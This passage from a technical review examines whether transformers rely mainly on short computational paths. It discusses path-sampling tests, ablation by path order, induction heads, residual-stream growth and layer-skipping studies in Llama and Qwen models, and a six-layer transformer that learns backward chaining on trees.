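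Dong and colleagues conclude that the transformer relies "almost exclusively on short paths", and compare this with the short effective paths in image networks. But the test may make the computation look shorter than it is, because a path of length one through the last layer uses a frozen attention pattern that the first five layers helped compute.

Another problem with the sampling is that the number of paths varies greatly with length, so a sample of fixed size covers very different shares of the paths at different lengths. The table shows these shares for a sample of ten.

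| Path length | Paths with 2 heads per layer | Share in a sample of 10 | Paths with 3 heads per layer | Share in a sample of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 83% | 18 | 56% |
| 2 | 60 | 17% | 135 | 7% |
| 3 | 160 | 6% | 540 | 1.9% |
| 4 | 240 | 4% | 1,215 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 192 | 5% | 1,458 | 0.7% |
| 6 | 64 | 16% | 729 | 1.4% |

A sample of ten includes most of the paths of length one but only one in 24 of those of length four. If paths of the same length do the task jointly, this makes the test much easier for short paths. But coverage can't explain the whole pattern. With two heads per layer, a sample of ten covers about the same share of the paths of length six as of those of length two, so coverage alone would make accuracy recover at length six. Dong and colleagues instead report a consistent decline.

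A more serious worry is that a random sample can miss a few important long paths. Training might shape three of the 240 paths of length four to do something useful and leave the rest as by-products of heads that serve other purposes. A random set of ten would usually contain none of the three, and when it did contain one, the other nine could hide its effect. This could explain why the accuracy of long paths varied much more between repetitions in the convex hull results, since some samples may have happened to include useful paths, but the variation could also be noise. A network with two heads per layer has only 729 paths, few enough to test each one separately.

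Dong and colleagues argue that because training uses all heads at once, each path learns to its full effectiveness. This doesn't seem right, since training optimizes the sum of the paths, not how well each path works alone. Suppose that on a binary task, the short paths label 90% of tokens correctly and favor neither label for the other 10%. A long path pushes that 10% toward the correct label and adds a little noise to the rest. On its own, the long path would get the 10% right and perform at chance on the others, for an accuracy of about 55%. In the full network, it would raise accuracy from 95% to 100%. Detecting this kind of contribution requires removing the long paths while leaving the short ones in place.

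## Ablation by path order in a two-layer transformer

Elhage and colleagues took a small language model with two attention layers and no MLPs, removed every path through two heads, kept the shorter paths, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Their models typically had 12 heads per layer. With the attention patterns held fixed, such a model has one direct path, 24 paths through a single head, and 144 paths through a head in each layer.

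### How one head feeds another

A head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream at each position. It compares the query at the current position with the key at every position it may attend to. This gives the head's attention pattern, which it uses to average the values.

A head in the second layer computes all three vectors from a stream that already contains the first layer's output. A first-layer head can therefore influence it in three ways:

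- **Query composition** changes what the later head looks for from the current position.
- **Key composition** changes which positions match what it is looking for.
- **Value composition** changes the information it moves once it has chosen where to attend.

Value composition is the simplest, because the two heads multiply out into a single path term, P₂P₁XW₁W₂, where 1 marks the earlier head and 2 the later one. An ordinary head with the pattern P₂P₁ and the matrix W₁W₂ would give the same output, so the pair is called a virtual attention head. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token form a virtual head that attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often see previous-token heads but no single heads that attend two tokens back, and suggest that virtual heads may already do this.

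Query and key composition don't multiply out like this. They change P₂ itself, and they do so inside the softmax.

Taylor counts ten terms for a model with one head in each of two layers. The later head's query, key and value can each come from either the embedding or the earlier head, which gives eight combinations. The other two terms are the direct path and the earlier head on its own. The count treats the softmax as linear, but it gives an idea of how much is left out when the attention patterns are frozen. Once the later head's pattern P₂ is fixed, only the choice of value remains, so the eight combinations become two and the ten terms become four.

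### Removing paths by length

Elhage and colleagues test the virtual heads without computing every path separately. They remove all paths above a given length by running the model several times and reusing saved outputs. They call a path through n heads an nth-order term, so in a model without MLPs, a path's order is its length.

The first run is normal and saves all the attention patterns, which every later run reuses. The second run saves each head's output but adds nothing to the stream. Each run after that saves the heads' new outputs but adds the ones saved in the previous run instead. Every run records the loss, which for a language model is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text and measured in nats.

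Let x be the embedding, and let A₁ and A₂ be the two attention layers with their patterns fixed.

| Run | Stream entering layer 2 | Outputs saved from layers 1 and 2 | Final stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | x | A₁x and A₂x | x |
| 3 | x + A₁x | A₁x and A₂x + A₂A₁x | x + A₁x + A₂x |
| 4 | x + A₁x | A₁x and A₂x + A₂A₁x | x + A₁x + A₂x + A₂A₁x |

Layer 2 computes the two-head term A₂A₁x in run 3, but that term doesn't reach the logits until run 4. Each run adds paths one head longer than the run before, and run 4 reproduces the intact model. The fall in loss from run 2 to run 3 measures the marginal effect of all single heads together, and the fall from run 3 to run 4 measures the marginal effect of all virtual heads together. A model with L attention layers needs L + 2 runs, so a model with 12 layers of 12 heads needs 14 runs to cover about 23 trillion paths.

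Elhage and colleagues found that the virtual heads had a "pretty small marginal effect". They also split the single-head terms by layer and concluded that the second-layer heads deserved the most attention.

The ablation gives evidence about the combined effect of all paths of a given length. Elhage and colleagues had already decided to ignore the virtual heads because the weights showed little sign of value composition, but they worried that many weak terms might matter together. Removing all the virtual heads at once tests this directly. The ablation also keeps the short paths in place, which avoids the problem with testing long paths alone.

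The loss may still make long paths look weaker than they are. Suppose the model has to choose between two tokens and starts with no preference. The single heads add 3 to the logit of the correct token, and the virtual heads then add another 3. The single heads lower the loss from 0.69 to 0.05 nats, and the virtual heads lower it from 0.05 to 0.002, so the first reduction is about 14 times as large for the same change in the logit. Averaging over tokens can also hide a large effect on a few of them. If the virtual heads lowered the loss by 2 nats on one token in a hundred and did nothing elsewhere, the average would fall by only 0.02.

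Layer normalisation makes these results somewhat uncertain. The models rescale the residual stream before each layer, and removing paths changes the scale. The published procedure fixes only the attention patterns, so part of each difference in loss may come from rescaling. Elhage and colleagues also warn that normalisation makes virtual heads built from different layers hard to compare, because their paths are rescaled differently.

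### The corrected composition diagram

Elhage and colleagues later published a correction that affects how much composition the model seems to contain. They had measured composition between two heads by multiplying the heads' weight matrices and comparing the norm of the product with the norms of the separate matrices. Their software reordered some of these products to save time. Reordering a product of two matrices preserves its trace but can change its norm, since AB can be zero when BA is not.

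The only significant composition in the original diagram was key composition with one first-layer head. The corrected diagram still shows that connection, but two of the second-layer heads also use the output of a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. According to the correction, "there is more attention head composition going on in that model than it seemed".

The error affected only this diagram, so the ablation result still holds. But the diagram was the original reason for ignoring virtual heads, so the ablation is now the better evidence that they matter little in this model.

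### Induction heads

The same model contains a mechanism that needs two heads in sequence. If a text contains "red fox" and later "red" again, an induction head raises the logit of "fox". It does this with the help of a head in the first layer:

1. At "fox", the first-layer head attends to the previous token and adds to the stream the information that "red" came just before.
2. At the second "red", the induction head's query looks for a position whose previous token was "red". The key at "fox" contains that information, so the two match.
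3. The induction head attends to "fox" and copies it to the output.

This is key composition. Elhage and colleagues tested the explanation on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together doesn't help. The induction heads still attended to the right tokens.

The ablation by path length can't detect this two-step mechanism. The word "fox" goes from the embedding through the induction head to the logits, a path of length one. The information that "red" came before "fox" passes through two heads, but it only affects where the induction head attends, and the saved attention pattern already records that. In run 2, the induction head therefore still attends to "fox" even though nothing from the first layer reaches the second. Run 3 then adds the output saved in run 2 to the stream, so the procedure counts the benefit as an effect of single heads.

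The virtual heads can therefore have a small effect even if two-head sequences have a large one. Elhage and colleagues say that their result rules out only value composition as important. They mention that variants of the algorithm could isolate query or key composition, but they report results only for values. If one instead recomputed the patterns in every run, the keys in run 2 would lack the information about previous tokens, so the induction heads could not use it to find their matches. Since run 3 adds the outputs saved in run 2, the benefit of induction would not reach the logits until run 4, and the measured effect of length two should be much larger.

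*In-context Learning and Induction Heads (2022)*, the follow-up paper, describes an ablation with the same limitation. It removes one head while keeping all the attention patterns fixed, which in an attention-only model amounts to subtracting every term containing that head from the logits. For the previous-token head, those terms are its direct effect on the logits and its virtual heads. The ablation would miss the head's main function, which is to direct where the induction heads attend. The paper also notes that one-layer models have heads that copy tokens but show much less in-context learning (the ability to use earlier text to predict later text) than two-layer models. This fits the view that the sequence of two heads matters.

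*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) tested the first layer's direct contribution to the output in another two-layer attention-only network. The network saw two labelled images of handwritten characters, then had to label a third image from one of the same two classes. The researchers removed the first layer's direct contribution while keeping the second layer's patterns and values from a normal run. Accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. Yet the first layer contained three previous-token heads, each enough on its own to bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. The first layer therefore affected the output almost entirely through the second. Because the ablation preserved both patterns and values, it doesn't show how much of that effect went through each.

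They also found that removing components one at a time can be misleading. Accuracy stayed at around 98% both when they removed the strongest induction head and when they kept only that head in the second layer. Removing any other single head in that layer made almost no difference, though several of them could do much of the task alone.

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained even smaller networks on sequences in which one of two names appears twice and the correct answer is the other name. A single layer with two heads solved the task perfectly, so it doesn't require heads in sequence. But a network with one head in each of two layers combined them mainly through queries and keys, as the larger model did. The task had only six names and 60 possible sequences, so this is weak evidence about language models,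 but it is another case where looking only at value paths would give the wrong idea of how the layers interact.

Gradients don't necessarily solve the problem. When an induction head puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change in the key hardly alters the attention pattern. Elhage and colleagues point out that a gradient method may then assign little importance to the token before the one attended to, even though that token produced the match.

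### Size and usefulness

A difference in loss measures whether paths improve the predictions, but paths can change the predictions a good deal without improving them. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured both the change and the improvement in a one-layer transformer with four heads, an MLP and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate it using features that are easier to interpret, and added a term to correct the remaining error. This let them write the model as about 331 million "virtual weights", such as the weight connecting one input token to one logit.

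A weight's effectiveness is the size of its effect on the output probabilities, and its helpfulness is the average rise in loss from removing it. If a weight adds a to the logit of a token with probability p, its effectiveness is approximately p(1 − p)a²/2, averaged over the text. Adding 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 50% gives an effectiveness of 0.125 nats, while doing the same for a token with a probability of 0.1% gives only 0.0005 nats. A large increase in an implausible token's logit has little effect because the other paths keep the token's probability low.

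One of their examples is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model receives in pieces. After "IN", it correctly predicts "E". On its own, the direct path scores "Mrs" highest, the attention path "ely" and the MLP path "ATION". All three give "E" a fairly high score, so "E" comes out highest when the scores are added. A test of each path in isolation, like the one on the sorting and convex hull tasks, would have marked all three as wrong.

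The largest weight on the direct path from "IN" points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only do harm, although its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the token's most effective weights. Turner and colleagues call such weights interference. They arise because the model has to fit many connections into a stream with only 256 dimensions, which creates some unwanted connections too. So even a path of length zero can have a large weight that serves no purpose.

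Effectiveness is a better guide to usefulness than raw weight. The most effective weights were almost all helpful, and the best of them had at least ten times the effect of any harmful weight. At moderate effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest raw weights raised the loss far more. These results support discarding connections with a small measured effect, at least in a one-layer model where each connection can be measured separately. They don't test the pruning bound, which concerns connections that nobody has measured yet.

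Turner and colleagues also found two routes of different lengths that nearly cancel. One feature in the transcoder responds to line breaks in code, and it receives information about a token's position both directly and through attention. When the direct input rises by 1, the input through attention falls by about 0.99, so their sum stays roughly constant. If the MLP counts as one component, the direct route begins a path of length one and the attention route begins a path of length two. Removing only one route would disturb the feature considerably, even though together they mostly act as a fixed offset.

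The virtual heads in the two-layer model might likewise change many predictions but have little effect on the loss, if they improved about as many predictions as they worsened. Comparing both the losses and the output probabilities in runs 3 and 4 would show whether this happens.

### Larger models

Elhage and colleagues expect that virtual heads may be much more important in larger models, partly because there are so many of them. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 ordinary heads, 9,504 virtual heads made from two heads and 380,160 made from three. Another reason is that ordinary heads are larger than some tasks require. An ordinary head has a single attention pattern and can copy 64 dimensions of information, which is more than it needs to note whether a passage is in the first or third person. A virtual head could do that without taking up a whole ordinary head.

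No published work seems to repeat the ablation on a larger model. Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, added a summary of follow-up research in February 2023. It lists several replications of the induction-head results but no further test of paths by length. A year later, Taylor called for somebody to check whether short paths dominate.

MLPs are probably part of the reason. One can still run the algorithm on a model with MLPs by saving and delaying their outputs along with those of the heads, and each run still lets signals pass through one more component in sequence. But the change from one run to the next is no longer a sum of separate path terms. Suppose the neuron that outputs only the excess of its input over 1 receives 0.6 from a short path and 0.6 from a longer one. The short path's signal arrives first and produces no output. When the longer path's signal arrives, the output rises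 to 0.2, and the procedure attributes all of it to the longer path. The early runs would also feed the later MLPs little more than the bare embedding, which is very different from their input in training, so a high loss in those runs could result from this unfamiliar input as much as from the missing long paths.

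## Layer contributions in Llama 3 and Qwen 3

Several groups have measured what individual layers contribute in larger models such as Llama 3, instead of removing paths by length. Their results are relevant to the usual argument for expecting long paths to matter less. Every component adds its output to a growing residual stream, so each output is a smaller part of the total, and a signal should fade a little more with each component it passes through. Researchers also use this argument to justify pruning in path searches.

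In these studies, a layer is one attention step with all its heads, plus the MLP that follows. A path can go through a head, the MLP or both in each layer, so a path through ten layers is ten to twenty components long.

### Why the stream grows

Suppose the embedding has length 1, and every attention step and every MLP adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the residual stream. After n additions, the stream has length √(n + 1). Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and so makes 160 additions. Under these assumptions, the first output is as long as the stream it joins, and the last is about 8% as long.

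*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) explains why an untrained network behaves roughly like this. Normalisation gives every attention step and MLP an input of a standard size, so their outputs have the same expected size at every depth. Later layers could learn larger weights so that their outputs grow with the residual stream, but most developers train with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which discourages this.

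Larger weights would also be an imprecise remedy. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that normalisation removes the stream's length at each token from a layer's input, so the layer can only match its output to the average length. The output will be too small at some tokens and too large at others. The stream stops growing only if the layers' outputs tend to point partly in the opposite direction to it.

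The growth also weakens what earlier components have written. If an early head wrote a vector of length 1 and the stream then grew from length 2 to length 10, that vector would fall from half the length of a component's normalised input to a tenth. Normalisation divides a signal on a long path by the stream's size at every component it passes through, and again before the unembedding. The signal shrinks each time unless the weights make up for it.

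We can estimate how much a component shrinks a signal from the length of its output relative to the stream. If the output is r times as long as the stream, and the component responds equally to every part of its input, a signal of length 1 comes out with length r. This r corresponds to the factor of 0.3 in the 12-block example.

An early measurement shows that later layers' outputs don't have to be smaller relative to the residual stream. In the 2023 forum post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, StefanHex and TurnTrout ran dozens of prompts through GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Between layers 5 and 41, the stream's norm grew by about 4.5% per layer, or nearly fivefold in total. The attention and MLP outputs grew at about the same rate, although attention seemed to fall behind from around layer 30. Later layers' outputs therefore mostly kept their size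 relative to the stream, while earlier outputs became a smaller part of it.

StefanHex and TurnTrout suggested that the growth in the residual stream's norm might be useful. A component that only receives the normalised stream can't easily subtract an old feature exactly, but it can overshadow the feature by writing a slightly larger vector. They also found that the norm fell in parts of some other models.

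### The drop in the middle of the network

Csordás and colleagues define a layer's relative contribution as the norm of its output divided by the norm of the residual stream it is added to. If a layer adds a vector of length 5 to a stream of length 50, its relative contribution is 0.1. They measured this on ten problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems.

In Llama 3.1 70B, the stream grew faster than the layers' outputs. The layers' relative contribution stayed fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. The drop was steepest for attention. The 8B and 405B versions had a similar drop.

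A growing stream alone would make the contributions fall gradually, but they drop suddenly at the middle, so the model has probably learned to use its two halves differently. Over much of the first half, the layers' outputs point partly against the stream, which suggests that they erase features, while in the second half they point partly along it, which suggests that they strengthen existing ones. Csordás and colleagues caution that comparing these directions can miss new features when a layer writes them while also erasing or strengthening old ones.

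A layer with a small relative contribution can still have a large effect on the logits. Suppose the residual stream is (20, 0) and a late layer adds (0, 1), a relative contribution of 0.05. Suppose also that the final normalisation scales the stream to length 1, giving roughly (1, 0.05). The unembedding then multiplies the second number by 60 to get the difference between two tokens' logits. Before the layer, the difference is 0 and the two tokens are equally likely. After it, the difference is about 3, and one token is about 20 times as likely as the other. If the layer had added (10, 0) instead, its relative contribution would have been ten times as large, but the difference would have stayed at 0.

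The same applies to a component in the middle of a path. A later head may compute its query from the second number alone, in which case the small output determines where the head attends. The estimate of r per component then fails, because it depends on components responding equally to every part of the stream.

### Skipping one layer

A more direct test is to skip a layer and measure how much the later layers change. Researchers had previously deleted blocks from image networks, but they mainly measured the effect on accuracy. Csordás and colleagues also measured the effect on every later layer.

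They first ran the model normally and recorded the stream hₗ entering each layer l. They then ran the same prompt without layer s and recorded the new stream h̄ₗ. The change in a later layer's contribution is

‖(hₗ₊₁ − hₗ) − (h̄ₗ₊₁ − h̄ₗ)‖ / ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖

For example, if a layer normally adds (3, 4) but adds (3, 1) when an earlier layer is missing, the change has length 3 and the original output has length 5, so the result is 0.6. If the layer's output did not change, the result would be 0.

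In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half changed later layers much more than skipping one in the second half. But the late layers were about as important as the early ones for the model's predictions, so a layer can make a small relative contribution and still have a large effect on the output. This also suggests that the late layers act mostly through short paths, from their own output straight to the unembedding.

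In a second version of the test, Csordás and colleagues skipped the layer only up to a randomly chosen position and measured the changes at later positions. A layer's output can affect those positions only through an attention head in a later layer. Layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect on later positions, except for a few near the top.

The results for the other models were less uniform:

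| Model | Relative contribution | Effect of skipped layers on later positions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 70B and 405B | Drops near the middle, rises in the last few layers | Much weaker in the second half |
| Qwen 3 8B and 14B | Steadier in later layers, especially in the 14B model | Weaker in the second half, but with less contrast |
| Qwen 3 32B | Larger in late layers than in early ones | Weak in late layers, but early layers also have little effect on one another |

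In Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, the early layers seem to collect information separately at each position, and the model starts combining information across positions only around layer 40. One layer then moves most of the information at once. So not all transformers share Llama's division into a first half whose layers depend on each other and a second half whose layers are more independent.

A long path can be strong only if each layer on it responds to the one before. If Llama's last 40 layers hardly respond to one another, strong paths through many of them are unlikely. But the first 40 layers do respond to one another, so a path could pass through all of them, using up to 80 attention and MLP components, and then go straight to the output. The result is therefore better evidence about where long paths are likely to matter than about how long they can be.

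The test also doesn't distinguish long paths from short ones. Skipping layer 10 changes layer 30 both directly and through the layers in between. To isolate the direct effect, Csordás and colleagues removed one layer's contribution from a later layer's input and did not pass the change on. Only certain pairs of layers had strong direct effects at later positions, and in some pairs the layers were far apart. The researchers interpret these interactions as mechanisms that span several layers, such as induction heads. Comparing the direct and total effects would give a rough idea of how much travels through intermediate layers, but they present the two separately.

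A score can also be low because strong responses in the heads of a later layer cancel each other. Csordás and colleagues record the largest change over all positions and prompts, so they are less likely to miss a connection that the model rarely uses. This makes the low scores in the second half more convincing but the high scores in the first half less so, since a single unusual token could produce them.

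### Whether harder problems use more layers

If a model solves a problem in several steps before it produces the next token, each step needs the result of the one before and has to happen in a later layer. Harder problems should then make more use of late layers. To check this, Csordás and colleagues computed a depth score,

d = Σ l·eₗ / Σ eₗ

where eₗ is the effect of skipping layer l, averaged over the later layers at later positions. The score is the average layer number, weighted by effect. They used 20 examples for each difficulty level in MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and for each number of steps in MQuAKE, a set of questions that combine several facts. The score did not rise with difficulty in either.

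They also replaced one token's vector at a chosen layer with an average, uninformative vector. In an arithmetic problem, all the tokens, including those for later steps of the calculation, mattered until about the middle of Llama 3.1 8B. If the model had worked through the steps in order, the tokens for later steps should have stayed important into deeper layers.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found similar results on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The models did not consistently use more of their layers as problems got harder, from everyday reasoning questions to school maths to competition problems. Models trained to write out long chains of reasoning did not use more of their layers either. Those models can spread a hard problem over many tokens, so they need not use more layers for each token.

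This also weakens the comparison, because a written solution contains many easy words, and an average over all of them could hide a few tokens that need many layers. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by asking for a single token. Its prompts described a family and asked how two members were related, which required combining two to ten relationships.

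The logit lens applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the network to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. In several larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, this method showed the correct answer beginning to emerge several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. Counterfactual patching also indicated that models generally use more layers to combine information across tokens when the chain is longer.

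Curth and colleagues describe this as limited evidence, and the answers were often wrong. Phi-4-Reasoning, a 14B model from Microsoft, reached up to 50% accuracy on ten-step chains in its middle layers but only 10% at the output. The patching experiments included every example in which changing a relationship changed the model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. Still, the results show a fixed depth score on MATH doesn't rule out extra depth at particular tokens.

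Training may explain some of the disagreement. Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on the family task and found clearer signs that harder examples used more layers. Csordás and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic and saw only a marginal change, in the last one or two tokens before the answer. However, small models that they trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more layers for later steps. This suggests that fixed depth is not built into the architecture, though they inspected only four examples by hand.

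*Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) searched for ways of repeating or skipping layers that would produce a correct answer. For most models, the share of solvable problems that needed such a change increased with the difficulty of the dataset. A model may therefore benefit from more steps than its normal pass provides, even if it doesn't use late layers more on hard problems.

### Effective depth and what late layers do

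Researchers use "effective depth" for the part of a network that contributes substantially to its output, but they measure it in different ways. Hu and colleagues use three definitions. One is the layer where layer outputs stop opposing the residual stream and start to reinforce it. The other two use the logit lens, which decodes a prediction from each layer: the layer where the difference between this prediction and the final one falls below half its maximum, and the layer where more than 30% of the top five tokens match the final ones.

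On GSM8K, the effective depth of Qwen 2.5 32B is 73%, 91% and 94% of its layers under these definitions. For one 1.5B model, the second definition gave layer 1 on GSM8K but layers 20 and 24 on the other two tasks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable, so their layer-skipping results are better evidence than the percentages. As in Llama, skipping layers in the second half affected later layers much less than skipping layers in the first half.

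Late layers may do more than fine-tune a prediction, even where they depend little on one another. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) studied four models on multiple-choice questions. By about the middle of the network, the permitted answers, such as A, B, C and D, had become the top predictions, and later layers selected among them.

They confirmed the division with a patching experiment on Pythia 6.9B. They took the vector at the answer position from a question about whether a text was positive or negative, and inserted it while the model answered a question with options A to D. The model still chose a letter when they inserted the vector in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it in a later one. Choosing the right letter is most of the task, so "refining the probabilities" can include the decision itself. But the experiment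 doesn't show whether that decision needs a long path through the late layers or many short ones that add up.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) argue for many short paths in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*. In Pythia models, most middle layers rotated the residual stream by similar, fairly small angles, and the outputs of successive layers pointed in largely unrelated directions. The angles were smaller in deeper models, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. In about 200 results from another family of models, the part of the loss that depends on depth also fell roughly in inverse proportion to depth. They conclude that most layers make similar estimates whose errors partly average out, much as in the ensemble account of image networks.

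Outputs that point in unrelated directions are weak evidence that layers work independently, though. An induction head depends on an earlier previous-token head, but the two write different information, so their outputs can be at right angles. Detecting the dependence requires an intervention, such as skipping a layer.

Although the angles are modest, they aren't small enough to rule out a large combined effect from long paths either. In Pythia-410m, which has 24 layers, a typical middle layer turned the stream by about 0.45 radians, or 26 degrees, which requires the layer's output to be at least 0.43 times as long as the stream. With a factor of 0.43 for each of the 22 middle layers, the combined effect is largest for paths through six or seven layers if all paths push the same way, and for paths through three if their directions are random. This estimate is rough because it again assumes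 that layers respond equally to every part of the stream.

The pattern also appears in protein models. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports that skipping early and middle layers had the largest effects on later computation in most of the models tested. ESM3 was an exception, as the weakest effects came mainly from skipping its earliest layers.

### Whether the growing stream is the cause

*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (Muhtar, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares language models of the same width with 12 to 32 layers. In deeper models, the values in the final residual stream varied more, and individual layers came closer to passing their input through unchanged. The researchers replaced each layer with its best linear approximation and counted the layer as useful if the loss rose by more than 10%. The paper reports that the share of useful layers fell from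 0.75 to 0.53 as depth increased, although its table lists all 12 layers of the smallest model as useful, and 18 of the 32 in the largest. By either set of figures, the deepest model had more useful layers in total, and it predicted text slightly better.

This definition of usefulness counts only a layer's nonlinear effects, so a linear layer could pass every other test of importance and still fail this one. The score for layer skipping also fell in deeper models, but part of that drop comes from the formula, which divides by the square root of the number of layers. Even if the average effect of skipping a layer stayed the same, the score would be 39% lower with 32 layers than with 12.

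Muhtar and colleagues found that several kinds of sparsity, such as using only some of a model's weights for each token, were associated with less growth and better use of layers. This fits the idea that growth makes late layers ineffective, but sparsity also changes other things.

In a more direct test, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, 2025) trained a 1.7B model with LayerNorm-Scaling, which limits the stream's growth by shrinking the normalised input more in deeper layers. By their measures, this model relied on its late layers even less than an ordinary one. This counts against the growing stream as the main cause, at least in a model of that size.

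They had more success when they started with a shallow model and repeatedly inserted copies of its middle layers during training. The resulting models had higher depth scores, and skipping late layers reduced their performance more. On one reasoning task, the ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. The better of the two growth methods raised accuracy on maths word problems from 13.8% to 18.6% without changing the loss on ordinary text. Two models with the same architecture and the same loss can therefore differ in how much they use their late layers.

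Some recent models no longer simply add up the layers' outputs. The Kimi team at Moonshot AI calls each layer's shrinking share of the total "dilution", according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). Their remedy, Attention Residuals, gives each layer a weighted average of earlier outputs, with weights computed for each token. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 divides its 93 layers into eight blocks and that each layer draws on at most nine sources, including the embedding. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model with a similar design, which still adds up outputs within each block.

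An early block's output can then reach a late layer with a large weight, no matter how many blocks are between them. The argument based on a growing sum applies only within blocks, and the strength of a longer path also depends on weights that can change from token to token.

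## A transformer trained to search trees

The measurements on Llama and Qwen do not establish that any particular answer needs a long path. This is easier to check with a multi-step task and a model small enough to analyze in detail. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with one attention head per layer to find paths through trees, then worked out how it did so.

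### The task

In a tree, every node except the root has exactly one parent. Suppose the root A has the children B and C. B leads to D, D leads to F, and C leads to G. The prompt lists the edges as pairs of nodes, followed by the goal and the root:

D F, B D, C G, A B, A C | F : A

The model has to continue with B, D, F. B is the hardest step, because nothing near A shows which of its two children leads to F. Going up from F is simpler, since each node has only one parent. F comes from D, D from B, and B from A. The model has to trace this path before it outputs B, and it can't write down intermediate steps.

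The trees had 16 nodes, with at most two children per node and a random leaf (a node without children) as the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, the model got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. The paper's formula gives about 2 × 10²⁰ possible labelled trees, so the model can't have memorised them.

### One edge per layer

In the example, the model finds B like this:

1. In layer 1, the head copies the first node of each edge to the position of the second. The position of F in "D F" then holds both D and F. At the last position, where the model makes its prediction, the same head copies in the goal, F.
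2. In layer 2, the query at the last position contains F. It matches the edge that ends in F, and the head copies that edge's first node, D.
3. In layer 3, the query contains D. It matches "B D", and the head copies B.

Brinkmann and colleagues call this "backward chaining", and they call the heads that look up a parent "deduction heads". These resemble induction heads, but they copy the token before the match instead of the one after it. The head in layer ℓ writes the node that is ℓ − 1 edges above the goal. So if the goal is d edges below the current node, the head in layer d writes the answer, and it depends on the output of every earlier head. Layers 2 to 6 can climb at most five edges.

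This long path runs through the heads' queries. The token B takes a shorter route. Layer 1 copies it from the start of "B D" to the end, and layer 3 copies it from there to the last position. If the goal were five edges away, the answer would still pass through only two heads as a value, but the chain that determines where the second head attends would be longer. Freezing the attention patterns, as in the ablation of the two-layer model, would hide this chain and make the task seem to need only paths through two heads.

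The paper calls the link between layers 1 and 2 "key composition". But its formula puts the copied goal on the query side, which also fits the mechanism it describes.

### Evidence for the mechanism

The researchers first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a given piece of information from the residual stream. They scored the probes by F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1. At the second node of an edge, the score for identifying the whole edge rose from 0.11 before layer 1 to 1.00 after it. At the positions where the model predicts the path, the score for identifying the goal rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

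A probe only shows that information is present, so the researchers also replaced the output of the head in layer ℓ with its output on a different tree that had the same node ℓ − 1 edges above the goal. If the head passes on only the identity of that node, the swap should not affect performance. For paths of up to five edges, the model kept close to 100% of its performance, measured by how far its loss was below that of a uniform guess.

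A head that had no effect on the output would also pass this test. That explanation seems unlikely here, because only attention moves information between positions and each layer has a single head, so the model has few other ways to bring a distant ancestor of the goal to the last position. On longer paths, however, the model does assemble part of the chain at another position and copy it over in one step.

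### Beyond five edges

A path in a 16-node tree can be much longer than five edges. For these longer paths, the heads in the first four layers still behave as described, but those in the last two behave differently. Swapping their outputs in the same way made the model assign high probability to wrong answers.

Brinkmann and colleagues found that the model also climbs the tree from other nodes at the same time, using positions whose own content it no longer needs, such as commas. They call these positions register tokens. In layer 1, the model assigns each register a node, and the following layers look up that node's ancestors. The goal comes after the edge list, so the registers within the list start without information about it. Many registers have a default node, which the model replaces if it is a leaf or hasn't yet appeared in the prompt.

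In the last layers, the model merges these chains. If the last position has climbed from the goal to some node X, and a register has climbed from X towards the root, one head can copy the register's whole chain to the last position. The model then uses fewer heads in sequence than the number of edges climbed.

A probe could read the expected chains from the registers after layer 4, with an F1 score of about 0.93. To test whether the model used these chains, the researchers replaced the registers' contents after that layer with those from another tree. This had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, very little effect at five, and a significant effect beyond that. The result also supports the simpler account of the short paths, since the model evidently doesn't need the registers for them.

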